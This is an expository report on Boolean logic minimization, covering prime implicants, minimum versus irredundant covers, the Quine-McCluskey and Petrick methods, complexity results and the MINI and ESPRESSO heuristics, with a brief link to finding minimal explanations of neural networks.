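# Logic minimization in hardware design and what it teaches about finding minimal explanations of neural networks

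## Boolean functions, covers and two meanings of "minimal"

Logic minimization is the search for the smallest formula or circuit that computes a given function of 0s and 1s. Engineers have worked on it since the 1950s, when the logician Willard Quine and the electrical engineer Edward McCluskey developed a systematic method. It is still a standard step in the software that turns a chip designer's description into gates. This exact method becomes too slow on large functions, so much of the later work went into heuristics, which usually give a good answer but do not guarantee the best one. More recently, neural network researchers have faced a similar problem in looking for the smallest set of inputs, or the smallest part of a network, that accounts for something the network does.

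### Functions, cubes and covers

A Boolean function takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Its truth table lists the output for each of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations, so a table for three inputs has eight rows and a table for thirty has more than a billion. For example, one function of a, b and c returns 1 when a has the same value as at least one of b and c, and 0 otherwise. With the values written in the order a, b, c, it returns 1 on 000, 001, 010, 101, 110 and 111, and 0 on 011 and 100.

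Engineers write a' for "not a", put letters side by side for AND, and use + for OR. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a cube, or product term, is an AND of literals. For example, the cube a'b' is true when a and b are both 0, whatever the value of c. The name comes from drawing the eight possible inputs of three variables as the corners of an ordinary cube, with an edge between any two that differ in a single digit. A product of three literals corresponds to a corner, a product of two to an edge, and a single literal to a face. With n variables, a cube of k literals contains 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ inputs, so shorter terms contain more inputs.

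An implicant is a cube that contains no input on which the function must be 0. It is prime if removing any literal would add such an input. *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, by Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, gives the same definition in terms of formulas: T is a prime implicant of f if f = 1 whenever T = 1, and this no longer holds if any literal is removed from T. In the example, a'b'c' is an implicant but not a prime one, because removing c' leaves a'b', which is also an implicant. Removing b' as well would leave a', which contains 011, where the output must be 0.

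The picture shows all the prime implicants of the example. The two inputs with output 0 are at opposite corners of the cube, and every face contains exactly one of them, so no single literal is an implicant. The largest implicants are therefore edges. Of the cube's twelve edges, three meet at each of the two corners with output 0, and the remaining six are the prime implicants.

A cover is a set of implicants that together include every input on which the function must be 1. Joining them with OR gives a formula for the function. Engineers call this OR of ANDs two-level logic because a signal passes through one layer of AND gates and then one OR gate. Theorists call it disjunctive normal form, or DNF.

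A designer often does not need a particular output on every input. A circuit that reads a decimal digit in four bits will receive only ten of the sixteen patterns, so either output is acceptable on the other six. Such inputs form the don't-care set. Allender and colleagues mark them with a star in the truth table and ask for the smallest formula that agrees with all the 0s and 1s. A cube may include starred inputs, but a cover need not contain any of them. The effect can be large. If either of the two 0 inputs in the example became a don't-care, every prime implicant would shrink to a single literal.

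### Why size mattered

One early target for these methods was the programmable logic array, a chip laid out as a grid. Each row computes one product term, and the output columns OR the rows together. The number of inputs and outputs fixes the grid's width, and the number of terms fixes its height. Removing a term therefore saves a row of chip area, which costs money. For this reason, *Two Level Logic Minimization*, a set of lecture slides from Georgia Tech, makes reducing the number of implicants the primary goal and reducing the number of literals the secondary one. Several outputs can also share a row. In the slides' four-row table for a function with two outputs, two rows serve both.

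A function can be built in multi-level logic instead of as a two-level formula. Multi-level logic uses a Boolean network, in which gates feed other gates to any depth and several gates can use the same intermediate result. The size of a function's smallest representation depends on which form is allowed. *The complexity of formula minimization* (Buchfuhrer, 2008) gives parity as the simplest case. A single XOR gate, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, computes parity with a linear number of inputs, while any DNF for parity needs exponential size. The three-variable example shows the same effect on a small scale. Two gates that test whether a equals b and whether a equals c, joined by an OR, compute the function, whereas the smallest OR of ANDs needs three cubes and six literals.

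Outside hardware, a short cover can also explain when something happens. Each implicant is a sufficient condition for the output to be 1. For example, if a and b are both 0, the output is 1 whatever the value of c. A prime implicant is a sufficient condition with no irrelevant part. A cover is a list of sufficient conditions, at least one of which holds whenever the output has to be 1. The fewer and shorter the conditions, the less a person has to read and check. A cover explains only behaviour, so it does not distinguish between two devices that have the same truth table but different gates.

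### The ring

The six edges of the example form a ring through all six inputs with output 1, and each edge shares one input with each of its two neighbours. The table lists the edges in order around the ring and marks which ones belong to each of three different covers.

| Cube | Inputs it contains | First minimum cover | Second minimum cover | A cover of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a'b' | 000, 001 | yes | | yes |
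| b'c | 001, 101 | | yes | yes |
| ac | 101, 111 | yes | | |
| ab | 111, 110 | | yes | yes |
| bc' | 110, 010 | yes | | yes |
| a'c' | 010, 000 | | yes | |

Six inputs need covering and no cube contains more than two of them, so every cover has at least three cubes. Three are enough only if they never overlap, which means taking every second edge of the ring. There are exactly two ways to do that:

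- a'b' + ac + bc'
- b'c + ab + a'c'

Both are minimum covers, meaning that no valid cover has fewer cubes. They also have the same number of literals, but they share no cubes. As explanations, they give different reasons for the same output. On input 000, the first formula yields 1 because a and b are both 0, while the second yields 1 because a and c are both 0. Both reasons are correct, and we can't choose between them by length.

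The cover of four cubes in the last column, a'b' + b'c + ab + bc', is irredundant, meaning that removing any one cube makes the formula wrong on some input. Only a'b' contains 000, only b'c contains 101, only ab contains 111, and only bc' contains 010. Every cube is also prime, so no literal can be removed either. Yet the function needs only three cubes. Getting from four to three requires an exchange, such as replacing b'c and ab with ac, which someone who tests only single deletions will never find.

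Both kinds of cover can be called "minimal" in everyday language, and the terms used in the literature do little to prevent confusion. In the Georgia Tech slides, "minimal" means irredundant, which is a local optimum, while "minimum" means the global optimum. The slides also define a weaker condition, that no implicant in the cover lies wholly inside another. All six cubes of the ring together meet this condition, although only half as many are needed. Kalla writes in *Two-Level Logic Optimization*, "Not every prime and irredundant cover is minimum, but the converse is true." The converse needs a small qualification, because if only the number of cubes counts, a minimum cover may contain a cube with a superfluous literal. One can always widen that cube to a prime implicant without adding to the total.

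Deleting redundant cubes at random misses the minimum cover one time in three, even on this function with only eight possible inputs. The procedure starts with all six cubes and repeatedly deletes a random cube whose removal leaves the function covered. After the first deletion, the two neighbours of the missing cube are indispensable, so three candidates remain. Deleting either of the two candidates next to those neighbours leads to a cover of three cubes. Deleting the other, which is directly opposite the first deleted cube, leaves four cubes that are all indispensable.

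The ring is awkward because it has no obvious starting point. NCKU's *Quine McCluskey method*, lecture slides from National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, work through this same function. They reach the first three-cube cover by trial and error, warn that the procedure doesn't guarantee a minimum, and then give the second, noting that two different prime implicants cover each input. If the output on 010 becomes 0, as in an example in the Georgia Tech slides, the ring opens into a chain of four cubes. Only a'b' now contains 000 and only ab contains 110, so both must be in any cover made of prime implicants. Engineers call such cubes essential, and the ring has none. In the chain, the one input left over, 101, can be covered by either b'c or ac, so there are still two minimum covers, but this is the only choice left once the essential cubes are in place.

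### How hard the problem is in principle

Theorists sort yes-or-no problems by what it takes to confirm an answer. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly (in time polynomial in the length of the input). A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP. The class Σ₂ᵖ (Sigma-2-p) is one level up, and its problems have the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, some quickly checkable condition holds?" Minimization has this form because the task is to decide whether there is a short formula X that agrees with the given formula on every input Y.

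Which of the two classes applies depends on how the function is given. Allender and colleagues prove that finding the smallest DNF is NP-complete (in NP and also NP-hard) even when the input is the whole truth table. Checking a proposed formula against every row then takes time proportional to the size of the table. But a designer with fifty variables has a formula or a circuit, whose truth table would have about 10¹⁵ rows. For this case, Buchfuhrer proves that deciding whether an equivalent formula with at most k literals exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which puts it among the hardest problems in the class. Checking one proposed formula is easier than the full problem, since a single input on which it differs from the original refutes it. Searching over all candidates adds the second layer of complexity.

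NP-hard does not mean "takes exponential time". The standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n variables satisfies an AND of three-literal ORs. For more than two decades many theorists worked from the exponential-time hypothesis, which is the assumption that 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm does not extend to NP problems in general. He also expects, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that it will never beat the solvers already used in practice.

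The P versus NP question, whether NP-hard problems have polynomial-time algorithms, was still open in December 2026. A negative answer would apply only to the worst case. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers that work well on the problems people care about. Chip design has depended for decades on practical problems being easier than the worst case, and Buchfuhrer remarks that engineers routinely handle fairly large minimization problems with heuristics.

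### Two senses of "circuit"

A neural network computes its output through many components, such as individual neurons or, in language models, attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The numbers a component produces on a given input are its activations. To test whether a component matters for some behaviour, researchers use patching, which means replacing its activations with other values, such as those from a different input, and checking whether the output changes. The components that seem to matter, together with the connections between them, form a subgraph of the network that researchers also call a circuit. This report uses "logic circuit" for a network of gates, which computes its function on its own, and "model circuit" for a subgraph of a neural network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. A model circuit's output depends partly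 on the values researchers supply for the rest of the network.

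## Exact minimization and why it did not scale

### Blake, Quine and the map makers

The logician Hugh McColl used the principle behind the exact method in 1878, and the mathematician Archie Blake proved it in 1937. Blake's canonical form of a function is the OR of all its prime implicants. We can derive it from any OR of ANDs for the function with a rule that engineers call consensus. When two cubes conflict in exactly one variable, with one containing the variable and the other its negation, the AND of their remaining literals is also an implicant. For example, ab and a'c yield bc, because if b and c are both 1, one of the two cubes is true whatever a is. Repeatedly adding such cubes and deleting every cube that lies inside another eventually leaves exactly the prime implicants.

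Quine, a philosopher, came to the same idea from formal logic, where Boolean functions are called truth functions. His 1952 paper, *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, uses the fact that every such function has a shortest OR of ANDs made only of prime implicants, so the search can ignore all other cubes. The procedure begins by listing every input that gives output 1. His 1955 paper avoids this listing by starting from the given formula and applying consensus.

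Engineers meanwhile worked with drawings. Edward Veitch published a chart for simplifying truth functions in 1952, and a year later Maurice Karnaugh rearranged it so that neighbouring cells always differ in one variable. This is Karnaugh's map of the ring function from the previous section:

| | bc = 00 | bc = 01 | bc = 11 | bc = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

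The last column also borders the first. The six adjacent pairs of 1s are the ring's prime implicants, and a person can see that there is no block of four, which would give a shorter cube. Beyond four variables, some cells that differ in one variable are no longer side by side on paper, so finding implicants by eye becomes unreliable. In 1956 McCluskey replaced the drawing with a table procedure that a clerk or a computer could follow.

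### The two steps on the ring

McCluskey's procedure first finds all the prime implicants. It groups the inputs with output 1 by how many 1s they contain, which for the ring gives four groups: 000, then 001 and 010, then 101 and 110, then 111. Two inputs can merge only if they differ in a single digit, so only neighbouring groups need comparing. Eight comparisons produce six merges, with a dash for the digit that no longer matters: 00-, 0-0, -01, -10, 1-1 and 11-. Two of these can merge in the next round only if their dashes are in the same place and they differ in one other digit. Only three pairs have matching dashes, such as 00- and 11-, and each pair differs in both remaining digits, so the merging stops. Every row that has not merged into a larger one is prime. Don't-care inputs are treated in this step as if their output were 1.

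To choose a cover, the designer then draws a chart with a row for each prime implicant and a column for each input that must give 1 (don't-cares get no column). Essential cubes go into the cover at once. The designer can also delete a row if another row of no greater cost covers everything it still covers, and a column if every row that covers a particular other column also covers it. These rules often complete the cover, but none of them applies to the ring, because every row and column in its chart has two marks and no row or column contains another.

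Stanley Petrick, then at the Air Force Cambridge Research Center, published a way through in 1956. It treats the choice itself as a Boolean formula. Let P, Q, R, S, T and U stand for "the cover includes a'b'", and likewise for b'c, ac, ab, bc' and a'c', in their order around the ring. Input 001 needs P or Q, input 101 needs Q or R, and so on, and a valid cover has to meet all six conditions:

(P + Q)(Q + R)(R + S)(S + T)(T + U)(U + P)

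Multiplying neighbouring brackets gives (Q + PR)(S + RT)(U + PT). Multiplying these out, and dropping every product that contains a shorter one, leaves

PRT + QSU + PQST + PRSU + QRTU

Each product is an irredundant cover, and every irredundant cover appears as one of the products. PRT and QSU are the two minimum covers. PQST is the four-cube cover that no single deletion can improve, and the ring has two more like it. Petrick's method therefore returns all the minimum covers, so the designer can see that there is a choice.

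Multiplying out the brackets can produce a large number of products. Six brackets of two terms each give 64 products without simplification along the way, and every further column multiplies the count again.

### Where the method breaks

In a cube over n variables, each variable appears plain, appears negated or is absent, so there are 3ⁿ cubes. Some functions have on the order of 3ⁿ/n prime implicants. One such function returns 1 when at least a third of its inputs are 1 and at least a third are 0. A cube is an implicant of this function only if it fixes at least n/3 variables at 1 and at least n/3 at 0. The prime implicants fix exactly n/3 at each value and leave the rest free, so there are n!/((n/3)!)³ of them. With three variables, this function is the ring with a negated.

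| Variables | Rows in the truth table | Prime implicants of the "thirds" function | Cubes in the smallest cover of exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 512 | 1,680 | 256 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 756,756 | 16,384 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 5.6 trillion | 540 million |

Even a short formula can have many prime implicants. A DNF with k terms has at most 2ᵏ − 1, which is over a million for twenty terms, and some formulas reach this bound. For example, ab + a'c has two terms but three prime implicants: ab, a'c and their consensus, bc.

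Choosing among the prime implicants on the chart is a case of set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. Set cover is NP-hard, and the rules for deleting rows and columns stop helping when they reach a core like the ring, which has to be solved by branching or multiplying.

Exclusive-or, or parity, fails for a different reason. Changing any one variable changes the output, so an implicant can't leave out any variable. Each cube therefore contains a single input, and since half of the 2ⁿ inputs give 1, every cover has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ cubes, no matter which algorithm finds it.

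By 1974, when IBM engineers published the heuristic program MINI, the best exact programs reportedly handled about 16 variables, but designers were working on problems with 20 to 30 variables.

### The theorems and their inputs

Later theoretical results explained why better programming had not made exact minimization scale. These results are easy to misquote because they depend on what the program receives as input and what it may return.

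| Input, together with a number k | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth table | Does some DNF with at most k terms compute it? | NP-complete |
| DNF formula | Does an equivalent DNF with at most k terms (or k literals) exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| DNF formula | Do some k of its own terms already suffice? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Any formula built from AND, OR and NOT | Does an equivalent formula with at most k occurrences of variables exist? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

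William Masek first proved the truth-table result in the 1970s, by a reduction from circuit satisfiability, and Allender and colleagues later found a much simpler proof. When the input is a truth table, the hardness lies entirely in choosing the cover. A table with N = 2ⁿ rows has 3ⁿ cubes, or about N^1.58, so a program can find all the prime implicants by testing every cube in time polynomial in the size of the table. A greedy program, which always takes the cube that covers the most uncovered inputs, finds a cover with at most 1 + ln N times the minimum number of cubes. For twenty variables that is a factor of about 15.

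Designers start from formulas, though, and there the guarantees are far worse. Christopher Umans proved around 2000 that minimizing a DNF is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In *Improved inapproximability factors for some $\Sigma_2^p$ minimization problems*, Dick and Umans (2009) proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even to come within a factor of n^(1/3−ε) of the fewest terms or the fewest literals, where n is the length of the input formula and ε > 0 is any constant. This improved on an earlier factor of n^(1/4−ε). For a formula a million symbols long, n^(1/3) is 100. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time minimizer can guarantee a factor much better than n^(1/3) on all large inputs.

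Restricting the program to deleting terms from the original formula makes the task no easier. Coming within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) of the smallest equivalent subset is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard. That subset may also be larger than the true minimum, as it is for the ring's irredundant cover of four terms.

Dick and Umans also show that the square root is the correct limit for one variant of the selection problem, which counts literals and assumes that the output depends on every variable. Their algorithm uses an oracle for NP questions, and the time to answer them isn't counted. If the formula has at least √n variables, the algorithm returns it unchanged, since any equivalent formula must mention all those variables and so can be at most √n times shorter. Otherwise there are fewer than 2^√n inputs to cover, and the greedy method's logarithmic guarantee again gives a factor of about √n.

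Even a single cube can be hard to shorten well. The function a + bcd has the implicant abcd. Deleting a first leaves bcd, which is prime, but deleting the other three literals leaves a, which is also prime and only a third as long. Given a DNF and one of its implicants, finding the shortest implicant among the subsets of its literals is Σ₂ᵖ-hard to approximate even within a factor of n^(1−ε), which is so large that it guarantees almost nothing. Researchers face the same problem when they look for short explanations of a classifier's decisions.

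Minimization is easier for some restricted forms. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* (2011) collects the results for CNF, which is an AND of ORs instead of DNF's OR of ANDs. Minimization is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for CNF in general. It is NP-complete for Horn formulas, where each OR has at most one unnegated literal, and takes polynomial time when each OR has at most two literals.

### What AI-assisted work changed in 2026

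The problem in the last row of the table was fully settled only in October 2026. Garey and Johnson had listed it as open in their 1979 book on NP-completeness. The 2008 proof by Buchfuhrer and Umans used a Turing reduction, which may use a formula minimizer several times to answer one question. The standard notion of completeness requires a many-one reduction, which translates each question into a single equivalent question. *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) presents such a reduction, which OpenAI's model GPT-Sol-6.1 discovered.

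The proof starts from a covering problem already known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Given n small formulas such that every input makes at least one of them true, the question is whether some k of them already have this property. The reduction gives each small formula a switch variable and builds a larger formula containing the condition "at least one of the n switches is off". If k of the small formulas suffice, this condition needs to mention only their k switches, which shortens the larger formula. Conversely, one can recover such a set of k from any equivalent formula that is short enough. To control the lengths, the proof replaces certain variables with ANDs of many new ones, so that every extra mention adds a lot of length. Buchfuhrer and Umans had used a similar construction, but their length limit depended on the minimum size of another formula, which they could find only by querying the minimizer.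 The new proof gives the limit explicitly. Jaakkola came to the problem from explainable AI, where a smallest equivalent formula serves as an explanation of a classifier that is faithful on all inputs.

The exponential-time hypothesis was refuted the same month, so hardness proofs that used it as a premise no longer establish hardness, although another premise may still support their conclusions. They include a proof from July 2026, *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, on logic circuits without NOT gates. The theorems in the table never relied on the hypothesis. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

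Less is known about unrestricted logic circuits. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide whether a circuit with at most k gates computes a given truth table. It is in NP, and theorists have long tried to prove it NP-complete. Using randomized reductions, they have succeeded for circuits with several outputs and for tables with don't-cares. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's October results, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none of them on this problem.

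In November an OpenAI model, while working towards a result about matrix multiplication, proved a new lower bound on the size of circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bound grows as n times a power of log n, whereas earlier bounds for problems of this kind were linear. The model's proof deals with networks of tensors, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplies a computer-checked translation to ordinary circuits of two-input gates. A bound of this size is still much too weak to prove that a large circuit is close to the minimum size.

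### Worst cases and working designs

Both the NP-complete and the Σ₂ᵖ-complete versions can be solved in polynomial time on all inputs if and only if P = NP. The theorems don't establish how hard it is to minimize the formulas designers work with. One contrived family of inputs is enough to prove hardness, and an engineer would not write the formula in Jaakkola's reduction, with its switches and padded variables. The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with input length, so they don't imply that exact minimization becomes infeasible at 20 or 30 variables.

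The exact method also does a lot of work that may be unnecessary. A function with a twenty-term formula has a cover of twenty cubes, yet the method may list a million prime implicants before choosing any. MINI avoided building that list by starting from the given terms and trying to improve them, but it could not guarantee a minimum.

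## Heuristic minimization from MINI to ESPRESSO, and how close it came

### MINI

The IBM engineers Se June Hong, R. G. Cain and D. L. Ostapko designed MINI to start with a valid cover, usually the designer's own table of product terms, and keep rewriting it. MINI tries to minimize only the number of cubes. Each cube occupies one row of a programmable logic array (PLA), and every row takes the same space, so shortening a cube is useful mainly when it helps remove another.

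MINI repeats three operations called expand, reduce and reshape. Expand drops literals from a cube for as long as it remains an implicant, then deletes any other cube that lies inside the enlarged one. Reduce shrinks a cube to the smallest one that still contains every input the other cubes miss. De Micheli's *Heuristic Two-Level Logic Optimization* describes reshape as enlarging one implicant in a pair and reducing the other. Only expand lowers the number of cubes. Reduce and reshape rearrange the cover to give the next expansion a new starting point, and the program stops when a whole round removes no cubes.

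On one test function, the nine-variable version of the "thirds" function from the previous section, MINI found a cover of 85 cubes, one more than the minimum. It also handled functions with 30 inputs and 40 outputs. It failed on the exclusive-or of 16 variables, but every cover of that function has at least 32,768 cubes, so no two-level minimizer could have found a small one.

Hong, Cain and Ostapko restricted their claims to what they called "shallow" functions, whose minimum cover has at most a few hundred cubes, however many variables there are. Engineers write specifications by hand and seldom need more than a few hundred terms, so most working designs are shallow. The three also proposed using MINI outside hardware, for diagnosis and games.

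### From MINI to ESPRESSO

Work on ESPRESSO began at IBM's Watson Research Center in the summer of 1981, according to *Multiple-Valued Logic Minimization for PLA Synthesis* (Rudell, 1986). Robert Brayton, Gary Hachtel, Curtis McMullen and Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli published the algorithms as a book in 1984 under the name ESPRESSO-II. Richard Rudell, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had finished a C version that January, and the university gave it away. His next version, ESPRESSO-MV, treats the outputs of a PLA as one extra variable with as many values as there are outputs. On the book's 56 examples, it needed 5,993 cubes and took 560 seconds, while the earlier C program needed 6,001 cubes and took 992 seconds.

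ESPRESSO keeps MINI's expand and reduce but puts much more work into choosing what to expand and what to delete. It handles three sets of inputs: those that must give 1 (the ON-set), those that must give 0 (the OFF-set) and the don't-cares. The user supplies covers for any two, and the program computes the third.

**Complement.** To find the OFF-set, the program picks a variable, sets it to 1 and then to 0, and complements the two simpler covers that result. It keeps splitting until each piece is trivial, such as a single cube, and then joins the answers. The same kind of recursion can check whether a cover is always 1. This check also finds redundant cubes, because a cube is redundant if the rest of the cover is always 1 when the cube's variables are fixed at the values it requires. The check is hard in the worst case, but Rudell found that it took only a small fraction of the running time.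 One reason is that splitting often produces covers in which each variable appears only plain or only negated. Such a cover is always 1 only if one of its cubes has no literals left, which is easy to detect.

**Expand.** Other programs of the period used simpler methods to expand cubes. PRESTO, its successor Prestol-II (University of Leuven) and POP (Berkeley) avoided computing the OFF-set by checking each enlarged cube against the function's own cover. A common approach was to scan a cube from left to right and drop every literal that could be removed. The result of this scan depends heavily on the order of the variables, and Rudell reports final covers several times larger than the optimum.

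ESPRESSO first marks the literals it can't drop. If an OFF-set cube conflicts with the current cube in only one variable, dropping that variable's literal would make the two overlap. Next, the program checks which other cubes of the cover an expansion could absorb whole, and chooses the expansion that absorbs the most. When there are none left to absorb, it drops literals to overlap as many other cubes as possible, and finally makes the cube as large as it can. Expanding directly to the largest prime implicant works badly, because a smaller one may absorb more of the cover. If some expansion of a cube can absorb another cube, the procedure is guaranteed to choose one that does.

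ESPRESSO's **Irredundant** step deletes cubes that the cover can do without. It first sorts the cubes into three groups, whereas a simpler program would test them one at a time and delete each unneeded one as it went. Cubes that contain an input no other cube in the cover contains must stay. Cubes that lie entirely within the union of these required cubes and the don't-cares can be deleted. Any one of the remaining cubes could be deleted, but not all of them together. To choose among them, ESPRESSO builds a small chart like McCluskey's and solves it with a greedy method that also applies the rules for deleting rows and columns.

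Starting from all six cubes in the ring, this always leaves three, whereas random deletion sometimes leaves four. Once the program picks a cube, the deletion rules remove its two neighbours, which makes the next cube on each side indispensable.

After the first expand and irredundant steps, ESPRESSO sets aside the essential prime implicants, which it can recognize without listing all the other primes. To test a prime implicant p, it takes the part of the function outside p, forms the consensus of each cube there with p, and checks whether the results, together with the don't-cares, cover p. If some input in p is left uncovered, no other prime implicant contains it, so p is essential. During the main loop the essential primes count as don't-cares, which leaves fewer cubes to process and lets the remaining cubes overlap them.

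The loop then repeats reduce, expand and irredundant until the number of cubes stops falling. Reduce shrinks cubes one at a time, and the first ones tend to shrink the most because neighbouring cubes still cover the inputs they share.

When the loop stalls, ESPRESSO tries a step called last gasp. It shrinks each cube independently, as far as the original cover allows, then tries to expand each shrunken cube to cover another one. It adds any prime implicants found this way to the cover, reruns the irredundant step, and restarts the loop if the cover has improved. An optional "strong" mode adds every prime implicant that contains a shrunken cube, unless there are too many. If the irredundant step then finds a true minimum among them, no single pass of the ordinary loop from the same starting cover could do better.

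Finally, the program puts the essential cubes back and removes unnecessary connections from the PLA. It also checks that the result agrees with the original function everywhere except on don't-cares.

### Leaving the four-cube cover

The four-cube cover of the ring, a'b' + b'c + ab + bc', shows why a minimizer sometimes has to shrink cubes. Every cube is prime and needed, so expand and irredundant can't change anything. But 001 is in both a'b' and b'c, and 110 is in both ab and bc'. Suppose reduce processes a'b' and bc' before the other two.

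| Stage | Cubes and the inputs they contain |
|---|---|
| Start | a'b' (000, 001), b'c (001, 101), ab (111, 110), bc' (110, 010) |
| After reduce | a'b'c' (000), b'c (001, 101), ab (111, 110), a'bc' (010) |
| After expand | a'c' (000, 010), b'c (001, 101), ab (111, 110) |

The reduced cover still has four cubes, now with ten literals instead of eight, but 000 and 010 can now merge. When the program expands a'b'c', the OFF-set input 100 conflicts with it only in a, so a' has to stay. Dropping b' gives a'c', which contains a'bc' and avoids both OFF-set inputs. The result is one of the two minimum covers, though ESPRESSO, unlike Petrick's method, doesn't show that there is another.

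The order of shrinking matters, though. If a'b' and ab shrink first, they become 000 and 111, which are at opposite corners and cannot merge. ESPRESSO-II's ordering rule runs into this problem. It starts with the largest cube and treats the others in order of how many variables differ from it. All four cubes here are the same size, and whichever one comes first, the rule puts the one that should shrink with it last. The program may still remove a cube if ties are broken luckily, because the two small cubes can each grow in two ways, and two of the four combinations make another cube redundant.

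MINI would use reshape at this point. It can move 001 from b'c to the cube containing only 000, which gives a'b' and leaves the single input 101. That input then merges with 111 into ac, so the cover becomes a'b' + ac + bc'. ESPRESSO relies on the last-gasp step instead. Shrinking all four cubes independently leaves 000, 101, 111 and 010, which no longer form a cover but can merge in pairs: 000 with 010 into a'c', and 101 with 111 into ac. Adding these two cubes to the original four completes the ring, from which irredundant picks three.

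Rudell tried random orders in both expand and reduce. Individual steps gave different results, but the final covers hardly changed, which he credits to the repeated passes and the last-gasp step.

### Measuring the distance to the minimum

Comparing heuristics with one another shows which is better, but not how much room for improvement is left. To find that out, Rudell built an exact solver from parts of ESPRESSO. It lists all the prime implicants and draws up a compressed chart using the method from ESPRESSO's irredundant step. It then branches by picking a cube and finding the best cover with it, then the best cover without it. It abandons a branch as soon as that branch can no longer beat the best cover found so far.

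The problems came from the Berkeley PLA test set. Of its 134 main functions, 111 came from chip designs in companies and universities, and 23 were mathematical functions such as multiplication and square root. Rudell's exact solver had five hours for each function on an Apollo workstation and solved 104. McBoole, a rival exact program from McGill University, solved 86, including three that Rudell's solver missed, so Rudell knew the minimum for 107.

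Rudell thought totals over such a mixed set could mislead, so he sorted the functions by how hard it was to choose a cover. In a "trivial" function, the essential cubes form a cover by themselves. In a "noncyclic" function, choosing essential cubes and deleting rows and columns completes the cover, as with the chain from the first section. In a "cyclic" function, those steps leave a core like the ring. For 17 functions, neither program could list the prime implicants. The cube counts in the table include only the functions that Rudell's solver finished.

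| Grade | Functions | Solved by Rudell's solver | ESPRESSO | ESPRESSO, strong mode | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 9 | 9 | 243 | 243 | 243 |
| Noncyclic | 56 | 54 | 3,371 | 3,361 | 3,360 |
| Cyclic, solved | 42 | 41 | 3,463 | 3,427 | 3,395 |
| Cyclic, unsolved | 10 | 0 | | | |
| Too many prime implicants | 17 | 0 | | | |
| Total | 134 | 104 | 7,077 | 7,031 | 6,998 |

In total, ESPRESSO used 79 more cubes than necessary, an excess of 1.1 percent, and took about a seventeenth of the exact solver's time. Its strong mode cut the excess to 33 cubes. The cyclic functions accounted for 68 of the 79 extra cubes in the normal mode and all but one of the 33 in the strong mode.

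On some functions, ESPRESSO missed the minimum by more than the average. It used 128 cubes for a four-bit multiplier that needs 121, and 200 for another arithmetic function that needs 189. Both results are almost 6 percent too large.

Prestol-II did about as well as ESPRESSO. On the 65 functions for which Rudell had its results, Prestol-II used 6,696 cubes in total and ESPRESSO used 6,693. Prestol-II found a better cover for the multiplier, with 124 cubes. The exact answers also exposed an incorrect published Prestol-II result for one function and an incorrect McBoole result for another. The programs' developers corrected both.

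The 1.1 percent figure applies only to functions that an exact solver could finish in 1986. The other 30 were harder for that solver and may have been harder for ESPRESSO too.

### Lower bounds

We can sometimes prove a heuristic answer optimal even when an exact search fails. The proof is a set of inputs, all with required output 1, no two of which lie in a common implicant. Each input needs its own cube, so every cover has at least as many cubes as the set has inputs. In the ring, 000, 101 and 110 form such a set, so any cover needs at least three cubes and a cover of three is optimal. Rudell calls these sets pairwise disjoint rows because the rows of his chart are inputs.

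Finding the largest such set is NP-hard, but any such set gives a correct bound, and a greedy search usually finds a reasonable one. The solver uses the bound to abandon branches that can't improve on the best cover found so far, and it stops when it finds a cover that matches the bound. The greedy covering method inside ESPRESSO can also compute the bound, so it can sometimes prove that its own choice is optimal.

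Five of the functions that neither exact program solved have a bound of this kind:

| Function | Lower bound | ESPRESSO | ESPRESSO, strong mode | Best known in 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9sym | 84 | 85 | 84 | 84 |
| ex5 | 59 | 74 | 72 | 67 |
| lin.rom | 125 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| max1024 | 239 | 274 | 267 | 267 |
| prom2 | 274 | 287 | 287 | 287 |

9sym is the nine-variable thirds function on which MINI had used 85 cubes, and the minimum number of cubes can be bounded by hand. Every implicant fixes at least three variables at 1, so it can contain only one input with exactly three 1s, the one in which all the other variables are 0. There are 84 inputs with exactly three 1s, so every cover has at least 84 cubes. The strong mode found a cover of 84, so 84 is the minimum, although neither exact program finished its search in five hours.

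For the other four functions, there is a gap between the bound and the heuristic's result, and we can't tell how much of it is due to the heuristic. The bound can be too low even on a tiny problem. Suppose there are three inputs to cover and three cubes, each containing a different pair of them. Any two inputs share a cube, so the bound is one, but a cover needs two cubes. On max1024, ESPRESSO's 274 cubes could be almost 15 percent above the minimum, or much closer to it.

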